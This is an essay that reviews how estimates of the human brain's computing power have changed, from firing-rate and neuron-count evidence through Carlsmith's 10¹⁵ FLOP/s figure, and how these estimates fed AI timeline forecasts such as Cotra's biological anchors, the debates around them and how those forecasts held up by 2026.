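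Newer recordings give lower rates. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*, a 2021 review, lists 0.1 to 1.4 spikes a second as typical for the human cortex, although some studies report 4 to 7. In one study of sleeping people, pyramidal cells fired about 0.3 times a second, and interneurons, which mostly connect to nearby cells, fired about twice a second.

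*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (2026) cites a review that found most evidence points to a distribution of firing rates that peaks just below one spike a second. The average is less certain, because a few very active neurons can raise it well above the peak. But the recordings and the energy budget rely on different measurements, and both make an average of 100 spikes a second look impossible.

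The authors of brain estimates were slow to use this evidence.

| Year | Author | Assumed spikes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1996 | Merkle, Mead, Freitas | 10 |
| 1997 | Sarpeshkar | 7.5 |
| 1998 | Bostrom | 100 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | 200 |
| 2005 | Dix | 100 |
| 2007 | Malickas | up to 1,000 |
| 2010 | Sarpeshkar | 5 |
| 2015 | Dettmers | 200 |
| 2015 | AI Impacts | 0.1–2 |
| 2017 | Tegmark | 1 |
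| 2020 | Carlsmith | 0.1–1 |

Nobody in the table assumed fewer than five spikes a second until 2015, twelve years after Lennie's article. Assuming one spike a second, Dix's estimate would have been 10¹⁴ instead of 10¹⁶. Some high estimates of the 2000s and 2010s therefore reflect a failure to keep up with neuroscience.

### How many neurons and synapses

Researchers have also lowered their estimates of the number of neurons, but not by enough to matter much here. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traces published counts from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981. By about 1991 most writers had settled on 100 billion, apparently without any study to support it.

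The usual modern figure, 86 billion neurons, comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely calculated that, with such a small sample, the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. The two ranges barely meet, and Goriely found no good explanation for the difference.

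*Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends the usual figure against these criticisms, although Lent's own group made the lower count. The dispute hardly matters for estimates of brain compute, because 99 billion is only 1.6 times 61 billion.

The number of neurons in the cortex is proportionally less certain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, compares three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. This twofold difference is small compared with the effect of the firing rate.

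Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found are between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, for a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Bostrom's and Kurzweil's assumptions are within this range. Mead's 1990 figure of 10¹⁶ synapses is ten times the top of the range.

### Two old estimates with new numbers

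Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and five bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. For his 1999 estimate, Kurzweil multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Each of the first four rows below changes only one of these numbers.

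| What changes | Current value | Bostrom, originally 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | Kurzweil, originally 2 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000–10,000 | 5 × 10¹⁶–5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁶–2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Spikes per second | 0.1–1 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴–2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| All four | as above | 9 × 10¹²–9 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10¹²–9 × 10¹⁴ |

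The firing rate makes by far the largest difference. Lowering it alone cuts Bostrom's estimate by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and Kurzweil's by 200 to 2,000. The last row is the same for both because they used the same formula. Counting 100 operations per spike instead of one, to allow for dendrites, learning and the shape of each signal, would raise that row's upper end to about 9 × 10¹⁶, which is still below Bostrom's original figure.

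Replacing only the firing rate in Kurzweil's formula with the lower one gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. He adopted 10¹⁴ in 2012, but he calculated it by counting pattern recognizers. His original figure of 200 seems to be a synapse's maximum rate rather than its usual one. In *The Singularity Is Near* he based the same figure on a reset time of five milliseconds, which allows at most 200 operations a second.

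The lower firing rate does not reduce the computation if the program updates every synapse at every time step. Bostrom linked his 100 signals a second to a simulation that advances in steps of 10 milliseconds. Carlsmith assumes that a program can skip the silent synapses, and treats the difficulty of doing this on existing chips as an engineering problem. The chip company Cerebras estimated that ordinary hardware wastes 50 to 98% of its multiplications when it runs artificial neural networks, because one of the numbers being multiplied is zero.

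Bostrom had already suspected that his inputs were too high. He gave 10¹⁷ as an upper bound and said the true value might be much lower, since large groups of neurons often fire together and carry the same signal. His lower bound was Moravec's 10¹⁴. Using the geometric midpoint of these bounds, about 3 × 10¹⁵, as his estimate would lower the median for 1996 to 1999 only from 3.6 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁵.

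Bostrom also considered raising the estimate tenfold, because the exact timing of signals can affect whether a neuron fires, and a simulation might therefore need steps of one millisecond. He decided against it because his other numbers seemed "too high rather than too low". He expected the best supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between about 2015 and 2024, so he wasn't defending a prediction about the distant future. Supercomputers passed those speeds in 2005 and 2018.

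### How Carlsmith arrived at 10¹⁵

Carlsmith's review for Open Philanthropy is the strongest test of the charge that authors raised their estimates to keep the brain ahead of computers. By 2020 the supercomputer Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so only a higher estimate would have kept the brain ahead. Carlsmith's median was about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, some 400 times lower, and the top of the range he found plausible, 10¹⁷, was a quarter of Fugaku's speed.

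He bases his range on two estimates, one for synapses and one for neuron firing. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second. At 1 to 100 FLOP each, processing them takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a summary of the review, he separately allows 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for determining when it fires. For 10¹¹ neurons, this also gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The upper end covers a neuron model that he expected many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessarily detailed.

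The allowance of 100 FLOP per arrival also has to cover learning, which Carlsmith considered one of his largest uncertainties. Simple models of learning strengthen a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together, and require only a few operations per spike. Others track changes over several timescales and require more. Many changes in synapses happen much more slowly than spikes, which suggests that a program could compute them less often. Some experts he consulted were sympathetic to allowing 1 to 100 FLOP. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, argued instead for estimates based on changes in ion channels, which would give a higher number.

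The brain also has slower ways of sending signals. Neurons release neuropeptides, large molecules that drift through the space between cells and affect whole groups of them. By one estimate, a nerve ending needs several hundred spikes to release a single packet. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, can also affect how neurons behave. There is about one glial cell per neuron, rather than the ten that people believed before better counts. Carlsmith thought these processes might matter to what the brain does without adding much to the computation, because they are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes.

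He put the chance that the brain needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%, partly because of a limit from physics. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary eight-bit addition takes in two eight-bit numbers and leaves one, so it erases at least eight bits. So 20 watts could power at most about 9 × 10²⁰ of these additions a second.

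This isn't a strict upper bound, because a computation can in principle avoid erasing bits, and nobody knows whether the brain works through operations like a computer's. But the brain seems to be far from the physical limit. A typical cortical spike releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Paul Christiano, one of the project's advisers, was very confident that the brain uses at least ten ATP molecules for every FLOP's worth of useful computation. With about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules available each second, that would limit the brain to the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

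Carlsmith also reported several higher estimates, but gave them limited weight because they might include computation that the brain's tasks don't require. Updating every synapse each millisecond would take at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Scaling up the neural networks that imitate retinal cells gave 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and the network that imitates one cortical neuron implied about 10²¹.

Carlsmith also looked for reasons to go below 10¹³. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells, fit it inside a skull, run it on little energy and encode its design in a small genome, and it couldn't start again with a better design. Human engineers face few of these constraints, so they might get the same results with much less computation. He found the arguments for smaller figures more convincing than those for larger ones, so he can hardly have been looking only for reasons to raise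 the estimate.

### Reasons to doubt the low figure

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts but didn't seek a representative sample. He found some through recommendations and professional connections, and other experts may have declined to discuss the subject. He thought his interviewees were probably more sympathetic to low figures than the field as a whole. The project grew out of arguments suggested by Dario Amodei, including the idea that one addition can represent a spike's effect at a synapse.

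Open Philanthropy also had an interest in the result, because it funds work on the risks of advanced AI, and that work is more urgent if such AI could arrive soon. The review shows no sign that this interest affected the estimate, and Carlsmith cautioned that his estimates did not mean human-level AI would arrive soon. Still, any bias from the choice of experts or the funder's concerns would more likely have lowered the estimate than raised it.

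Carlsmith also points out that it is easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that it is required. One working program would prove that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. To prove that a computer needs more, someone would have to rule out every program that might run on that much. As programmers find better methods, the smallest amount known to be enough can fall, but it can't rise unless an earlier demonstration was wrong. Falling estimates are therefore partly to be expected when the question is how much is enough, even without new findings about the brain.

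In 2020, however, nobody had a program that could do everything a brain can do, so Carlsmith had to argue from models of the brain's parts. Such models had not yet reproduced even very small nervous systems. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. But as of his review, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

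The firing rate could also be wrong. Some of the experts suggested an average of around ten spikes a second, which would raise the top of Carlsmith's range to 10¹⁸. For the cortex to fire at that rate, Lennie's energy budget would have to be wrong by a factor of about 60. A low firing rate is much better supported than the assumption that each spike needs only 1 to 100 FLOP, so a future increase in the estimate is more likely to come from the FLOP per spike than from the number of spikes.

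### Did neural networks lower the estimates?

Tegmark and Drexler also gave figures of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s shortly before Carlsmith's review. By then, artificial neural networks roughly matched people in some tests of image and speech recognition. This success might have persuaded authors that the brain needed less computation than they had thought.

Tegmark's 2017 estimate doesn't depend on that success. According to Carlsmith's endnotes, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10,000 connections and one spike a second. He assumed twice as many synapses as Bostrom, a hundredth of the firing rate, and one operation per signal instead of five bits. Together, these differences make his estimate 250 times lower than Bostrom's unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷. Tegmark also warned that there were "many poorly understood complications".

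Drexler based his 2019 estimate entirely on neural networks, comparing the computation that existing networks need with the share of the brain that might do the same job. Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system, runs on about 10⁹ FLOP/s. If the brain uses a thousandth of its capacity for similar work, the whole brain is equivalent to 10¹² FLOP/s. For the whole brain to be equivalent to more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, speech recognition would have to take less than a millionth of its capacity, or about 86,000 average neurons.

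Drexler made similar comparisons with networks that recognise images and translate text. He concluded that a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s had 10 to 1,000 times the capacity of the brain, which puts the brain at 10¹² to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. His 10¹⁵ is therefore the speed of the machine, not the brain. Replacing it with the midpoint of his range for the brain, 10¹³, would remove the rise in functional estimates between 1988 and 2019, which had been the best evidence for upward drift.

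The weak point in Drexler's method is the share of the brain he assigned to each task. Carlsmith had the same problem with an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to handle ten pictures a second. The visual cortex contains roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. If the classifier did everything the visual cortex does, the estimate for the whole brain would be only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s, but if it did a hundredth of that work, the estimate would be 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

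Neuroscientists don't know which share is right, because the visual cortex does much more than classify pictures. In mice, the animal's own movements affect activity in the primary visual cortex. In one study of 307 neurons in the same area in monkeys, only about half had more than 15% of the variation in their firing that could be explained by the picture shown. Carlsmith used vision networks only as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ was not far too low.

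The networks trained to predict the firing of individual cells point towards higher estimates, so an author impressed by neural networks could have used them to support either 10¹² or 10²¹.

Carlsmith could have reached 10¹⁵ without any of these networks, using firing rates that Lennie had published in 2003 and a simple estimate of the computation per spike. In 1998 Bostrom thought it "a good bet" that strongly simplified neurons would be enough, and Kurzweil's 1999 estimate counted one calculation per signal. The success of networks built from simple units probably made such simplifications more convincing. But the agreement among Tegmark, Carlsmith and Drexler should not add much confidence, since Tegmark and Carlsmith used the same basic formula and Carlsmith consulted Drexler as one of his experts.

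If neural networks did lower the estimates, the progress of machines had the opposite effect from the one critics describe. A program that does part of the brain's work with little computation is better evidence than the failure of a fast computer without the right software. But this evidence is selective, because Drexler could include only tasks that some network already performed well. The abilities that no program had yet reproduced may need the most computation.

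## What the revisions mean for timelines based on brain compute

This formula turns a brain compute estimate into a date:

years to wait = log(requirement ÷ compute available now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Moravec and Kurzweil assumed that human-level AI would require a computer as fast as the brain. An error in their estimates of the brain's speed changes the predicted date less than one might expect, because the formula for the date uses the logarithm of that speed. An error in the assumed growth rate of computing power lengthens or shortens the whole predicted wait.

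In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, changed the requirement from running a brain-sized system to training one. She explained why in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Earlier forecasts had tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030, which she thought was too early because the forecasters had underestimated how hard it would be to find the right program once a computer could run it.

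### How Cotra got from 10¹⁵ to a date

Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, is about AI that would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. She assumed that someone would build it by training one very large neural network. Training runs the network on an enormous number of examples and adjusts its parameters a little each time to reduce its errors. The computation needed for training is therefore a total number of operations, in FLOP, while the brain estimates are speeds, in FLOP/s.

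She started from Carlsmith's central value of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She divided it by ten, because a transformative system would not have to do everything a brain does, and multiplied it by a hundred, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and record less detail. The comparison depends on the measure, since solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to make. This gave a network that needs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words.

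The training requirement is then a product of three numbers:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × data points

The middle factor is the least certain. Cotra called it the effective horizon length, meaning how much data the system must process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A true-or-false question about a sentence requires only reading the sentence, while a skill like running a business might require months of experience. Cotra used three ranges: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years.

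With 10¹³ data points, the number Yudkowsky quotes from Cotra's report, a horizon of 30 seconds gives 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, nine hours gives 3 × 10³³, and one year gives 3 × 10³⁶. Cotra's medians are 3 to 30 times higher. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary by a group that studies trends in AI, lists these medians with three other ways of deriving a requirement from biology and the weight she gave to each.

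| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | training takes about what a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network learns from seconds or minutes of data at a time | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | the network has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | as above, with hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
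| Neural network, long horizon | as above, with weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | training takes as much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these are far too low.

The requirements are for 2020 training methods. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve them every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the most expensive training run would double every two years after 2025. She capped that spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP. Her combined estimate was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050. When she announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described her numbers as "very much in flux".

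The formula at the start of this section gives a result close to her median. The largest training run as of 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, took about 10²³ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10¹¹ times higher. Multiplied together, her assumptions for the years after 2025 give growth of about 2.5-fold a year, which would close that gap in 29 years.

### A moved goalpost or a correction

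The figure of 10¹⁵ is a rate in FLOP/s, while 3 × 10³⁴ is a total in FLOP, so plotting them on the same chart would greatly exaggerate the increase. A computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's central requirement is about ten orders of magnitude higher than that total, but her estimate of the brain's own computing power was lower than Kurzweil's 1999 estimate.

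The timing looks suspicious because a much larger requirement appeared just as the old one stopped being an obstacle. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, and by 2020 some people were arguing that human-level AI must be close because a computer as powerful as the brain cost only $1,000 or $10,000.

But the change came from a shift in how programmers build AI, not from how fast computers were compared with brains. The best account of this shift is by a fierce critic of Cotra's report. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) points out that when Moravec wrote *Mind Children*, programmers got a computer to play chess by writing a search procedure and running it. Nobody could train a neural network more than a few layers deep. As late as 2007, the leading entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 models, because nobody had a standard way to get better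 results by using much more computation on one model. Using millions of times as much computation to train a system as to run it became normal only after that.

Moravec could not have known how much computing training would take, although his own slow experiments had taught him that finding a program takes computing time. Adding training to the forecast counts as a correction, because someone who knew how neural networks learn, but nothing about the speed of computers, would still agree that it should be included.

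Two of Cotra's smaller adjustments are closer to what critics suspect. According to Epoch AI, she raised her lifetime anchor from about 10²⁷ FLOP to a final median of 10²⁸. One reason was that the lower figure implied a substantial chance that a system trained with as much computation as AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, would be transformative, and AlphaStar was not. She also raised the genome anchor, partly because nobody had yet built transformative AI.

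In both cases she raised a training requirement because machines had come near it without succeeding. That would be a bad reason to raise an estimate of what it takes to *run* a brain, but a training requirement is supposed to include the compute needed to find the software. If someone uses that much compute to train a system with current methods and gets a game-playing program, that is evidence the requirement was too low, though one system trained for one game is weak evidence about what a more general one could do. The two anchors together had only 15% of the weight, so these adjustments can't have moved the median far.

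### Yudkowsky's case against the whole method

Yudkowsky wrote his criticism as a series of imaginary conversations with Moravec, with someone who had estimated the computation performed by evolution, and with Open Philanthropy. Each forecaster corrects the last one's mistake and picks a new biological quantity, and Yudkowsky tells each of them that the method still does not work.

He mainly argues that when human-level AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. The amount of computation used by evolution's design is little evidence of how much engineers will need for a different design. He points out that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People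 see that this is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks a forecast based on computation seems more reasonable only because people know so little about how brains and chips use computation.

He also tested Cotra's assumption about better methods against the past. If the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years, it fell about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021. A programmer with the techniques of 2006 and fifty times as much computing power should then be able to match any AI system of 2021. He thought this was clearly false, because in 2006 extra computing power did not make networks much better. The objection is a good one, because a smooth rate of improvement describes how existing abilities come to need less computation, and leaves out new methods that make an ability possible for the first time.

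Finally, Yudkowsky noted that Cotra's median of 2050 was thirty years away. The writer Charles Platt had joked decades earlier that forecasters always put AI thirty years in the future. Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's model had enough adjustable numbers to produce the answer that sounded reasonable, and he singled out her assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, read the report as giving a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. He argued that if training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, then by the time someone can afford to do it, someone will probably have built transformative AI that way or found a cheaper way. A new kind of AI would make the date earlier, so it would not count against the method. In an earlier essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding,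 not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he said he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard and still found the report useful.

This answers the 20-watt argument fairly well, since a bound doesn't require engineers to use computation the way brains do. But the bound holds only if brute force works, which Yudkowsky doubted. He guessed that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. The forecast is also hard to refute, because AI arriving early would be consistent with an upper bound, and only a long delay after the computing power became affordable would count against it. Cotra, however, didn't treat her median purely as a bound. She thought that routes to AI that need less computation made it too late and that obstacles such as a shortage of training data made it too early, and she took it as a rough central estimate.

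On Platt's law, Karnofsky replied that past forecasts did not fit a thirty-year rule closely, that his own median was forty years away, and that some people who had read the same report expected transformative AI within fifteen years. He also defended Moravec. Karnofsky then expected transformative AI around 2060, and by that standard Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 looked impressive beside the usual view that it was nowhere near. This defense is partly circular, because it judges old forecasts by a newer forecast rather than by the arrival of the technology. But it has become stronger as forecasters have moved their dates closer.

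Yudkowsky also made Moravec's record look worse than it was. His imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI in 2010. In the comments, Paul Christiano quoted the passage from *Mind Children* that seemed to be the source. There, Moravec predicts only that a $10 million supercomputer would be fast enough before 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2030. Christiano read the book as predicting a transformation somewhere between those dates, with wide error bars, in which case the "trick" had not yet failed in 2021.

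### Shulman's defence of compute

In the most popular comment under Yudkowsky's post, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that progress in AI comes from computing power, human research effort and time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and research effort by only a few, so he thought forecasters should pay most attention to computing power. He added that it also helps researchers indirectly, by letting them run more experiments and by making it worthwhile to invent methods that need a lot of computation.

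Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected that a constant number of researchers still produces new algorithms every year, so slow growth in research effort doesn't mean slow growth in knowledge. She asked whether anyone believed that somewhat more computing power would let the search methods of old chess programs match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, or that the scripted chatbots of the 1960s could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

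Mark Xu suggested a way to reconcile the two views. Each algorithm performs better with more computation up to some point, then levels off. New algorithms may be only a little better than old ones on small computers, but they keep getting better on large ones. Researchers therefore need new algorithms to benefit from new hardware, and often find them only once they have the hardware.

In chess, whether hardware or software mattered more depends on the standard of play. Christiano compared a program that won a world computer championship in 1995 with a modern one. Modern software could have cut the computing cost of winning that championship to about a fiftieth, and modern hardware could have cut it to far less than a thousandth, so hardware mattered more. But software mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old program could not make good use of that much extra computation.

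Later work partly supports Shulman. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* reports a review in which Chicago researchers found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of computation to develop and test. *Recent and Forecasted Rates of Software and Hardware* collects estimates of how much of AI's progress comes from software, which range from 5% to about 50%. Even at 50%, computing power matters as much as everything else combined, but a forecast that gets the other half wrong can still miss by decades.

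### What a factor of ten costs in years

Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec defends his estimate by saying that two tenfold errors in the same direction would move his date by only about seven years. The arithmetic is right if computers double in power every year. The table shows how long a higher compute requirement would delay the date at that growth rate and at four others.

| Growth in available compute | Tenfold rise | Hundredfold | 10,000-fold | Millionfold |
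|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 18 months | 5 years | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Doubles every year | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13 | 20 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 11 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

The first two rows cover only the price or speed of hardware. The rates in the others are much faster because they also include spending and better algorithms. The 2.5-fold rate comes from Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, and the 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold rates come from a later comparison of her forecast with what happened.

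Moravec's hundredfold increase delays a forecast by ten years if computing power doubles every 18 months. If it doubles every year, as he believed by 1998, the delay is less than seven years, and at the 10.7-fold rate it is about two. A disagreement as large as the one between Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and Dettmers's 10²¹ would matter at any of these rates.

Cotra's neural network anchors magnify errors in the brain estimate. A higher estimate implies a larger network, which needs more data, so the estimate enters the calculation twice. If the data needed grows in proportion to the size of the network, a tenfold rise in the brain estimate raises the training requirement a hundredfold, and Moravec's hundredfold rise would raise it 10,000-fold. That would add ten years to the timeline at Cotra's long-run growth rate and about four at the 10.7-fold rate. Carlsmith's plausible range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s,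 would likewise spread the requirement over eight orders of magnitude, or twenty years at Cotra's rate. Most of her uncertainty came from elsewhere, though, since her estimates of the training requirement covered about 22 orders of magnitude.

### How the forecast turned out

By 2026 most forecasters thought a median of 2050 was too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander looks for the mistake. He relies on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared the assumptions of Cotra and her colleague Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's measurements.

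Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computation well, but they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better methods would make computation go about 30% further each year, but the measured improvement was about 200%. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in raw computing power, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold.

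The 3.6-fold figure is hard to reconcile with Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, which give 2.5-fold growth a year. She expected spending to grow faster up to 2025, so 3.6 may be right for the early years. It may also be a mistake, since it equals the measured growth in raw computing power. Growth from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would take until about 2049 at 2.5-fold a year, 2041 at 3.6-fold and 2031 at 10.7-fold.

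Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image-recognition programs, by Hernandez and Brown. They found that a program from 2019 needed 44 times less computation than one from 2012 to reach the same score, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with the requirement halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a simple test like image recognition, but not at a transformative system that nobody has built. In the rough calculation above, keeping the 16-month rate would have brought the date forward by about six years, to 2043. The rest of the error came from the study itself. According to Alexander, later research found that progress looks up to ten times slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, than on the hardest ones.

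Yudkowsky had therefore picked the right number to distrust, but that doesn't show Cotra adjusted it to reach thirty years. She gave her reasons for using a slower rate, wrote that it was the part of the model she had spent the least time on, and expected many readers to change it.

With Epoch AI's numbers, Crox's version of Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030. Growth rates account for only part of that change, moving the date from 2040 to late 2034 on their own. Crox also cut the requirement for automating the whole economy by nearly four orders of magnitude, from about 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², because AI systems of 2024 could already do a small share of AI research. A forecaster who wanted to make AI seem far off would have had no reason to lower the requirement.

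The measured rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates of roughly three- or fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold from how much less computation later models need to match an earlier one. A commenter on that post objects that this result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods. If the higher rates applied to the best models, a tenfold error in the brain estimate would shift the timeline by about half a year.

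Alexander thinks Cotra's anchors held up better than her growth rates, perhaps by luck. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He also credits her with seeing that progress would be fairly smooth and come from more computation. The new kind of AI that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared, though he was right that 2050 was too late.

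### Training runs longer than a human lifetime

A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 32. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took a tenth of that, and training Google's PaLM in 2022 took 2.5 times as much. By June 2025, developers had trained more than 30 models with over 10²⁵ FLOP each, more than ten times the brain's total, according to Longterm Wiki, which draws on Epoch AI's database. If the largest training runs have grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, they reached about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, or 200 times the brain's total.

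PaLM was far from being able to do everything an adult can, so a lifetime's computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. This doesn't show that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too low for the brain. PaLM started with random parameters rather than a brain already organised by evolution, and it learned mostly from text rather than from seeing, moving and talking to people. Either difference could explain the shortfall, as could a brain estimate that is a thousand times too low. Raising the estimate to 10¹⁸ *because* models trained with a lifetime's computation had not matched people would mean changing the threshold after models had reached it.

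Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison must also count improvements in algorithms since then. Growth of 10.7-fold a year from 10²³ FLOP gives the equivalent of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2026. By this estimate, AI developers passed the lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2025. The short-horizon anchor is still several hundred times higher than their current level, and at that rate they would reach it around the end of 2028.

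Models at this level have impressive but uneven abilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take people. When Alexander wrote, models had gone from tasks of seconds to tasks of hours and were close to a full day. By December 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yudkowsky's guess that networks like GPT-3 would soon stop improving looks wrong, though the latest systems also depend on training methods that GPT-3 did not have. But the world economy is not doubling every two and a half years, so passing the lifetime anchor has not produced transformative AI as Cotra defined it. She had given that anchor a weight of only 5%.

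Alexander takes METR's results as a sign that Cotra's short-horizon anchor is too low, because models can already do tasks that take seconds but are not yet transformative. He may be confusing how long a finished system can work, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which was the amount of data needed to judge a small change during training. A system trained on short examples might still learn to do long tasks.

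Some forecasters no longer base their timelines on the brain's computing power. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits Moravec, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg with a "surprisingly good track record" compared with what most of their contemporaries would probably have said. But it argues that test results have become better evidence than the brain about how much computation human-level AI needs. It extends METR's trend to the task length at which the forecasters think AI could take over all of a leading company's programming, so raising the brain estimate from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ would not change the date.

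The required task length is still a guess, and forecasters could raise it as AI systems get closer to it, just as they could raise a brain estimate. The group's April 2025 model gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman programmer, and its new model gives 2032. The group attributes most of the delay to changes in how it models AI's contribution to AI development, and less to new evidence about what AI can do.
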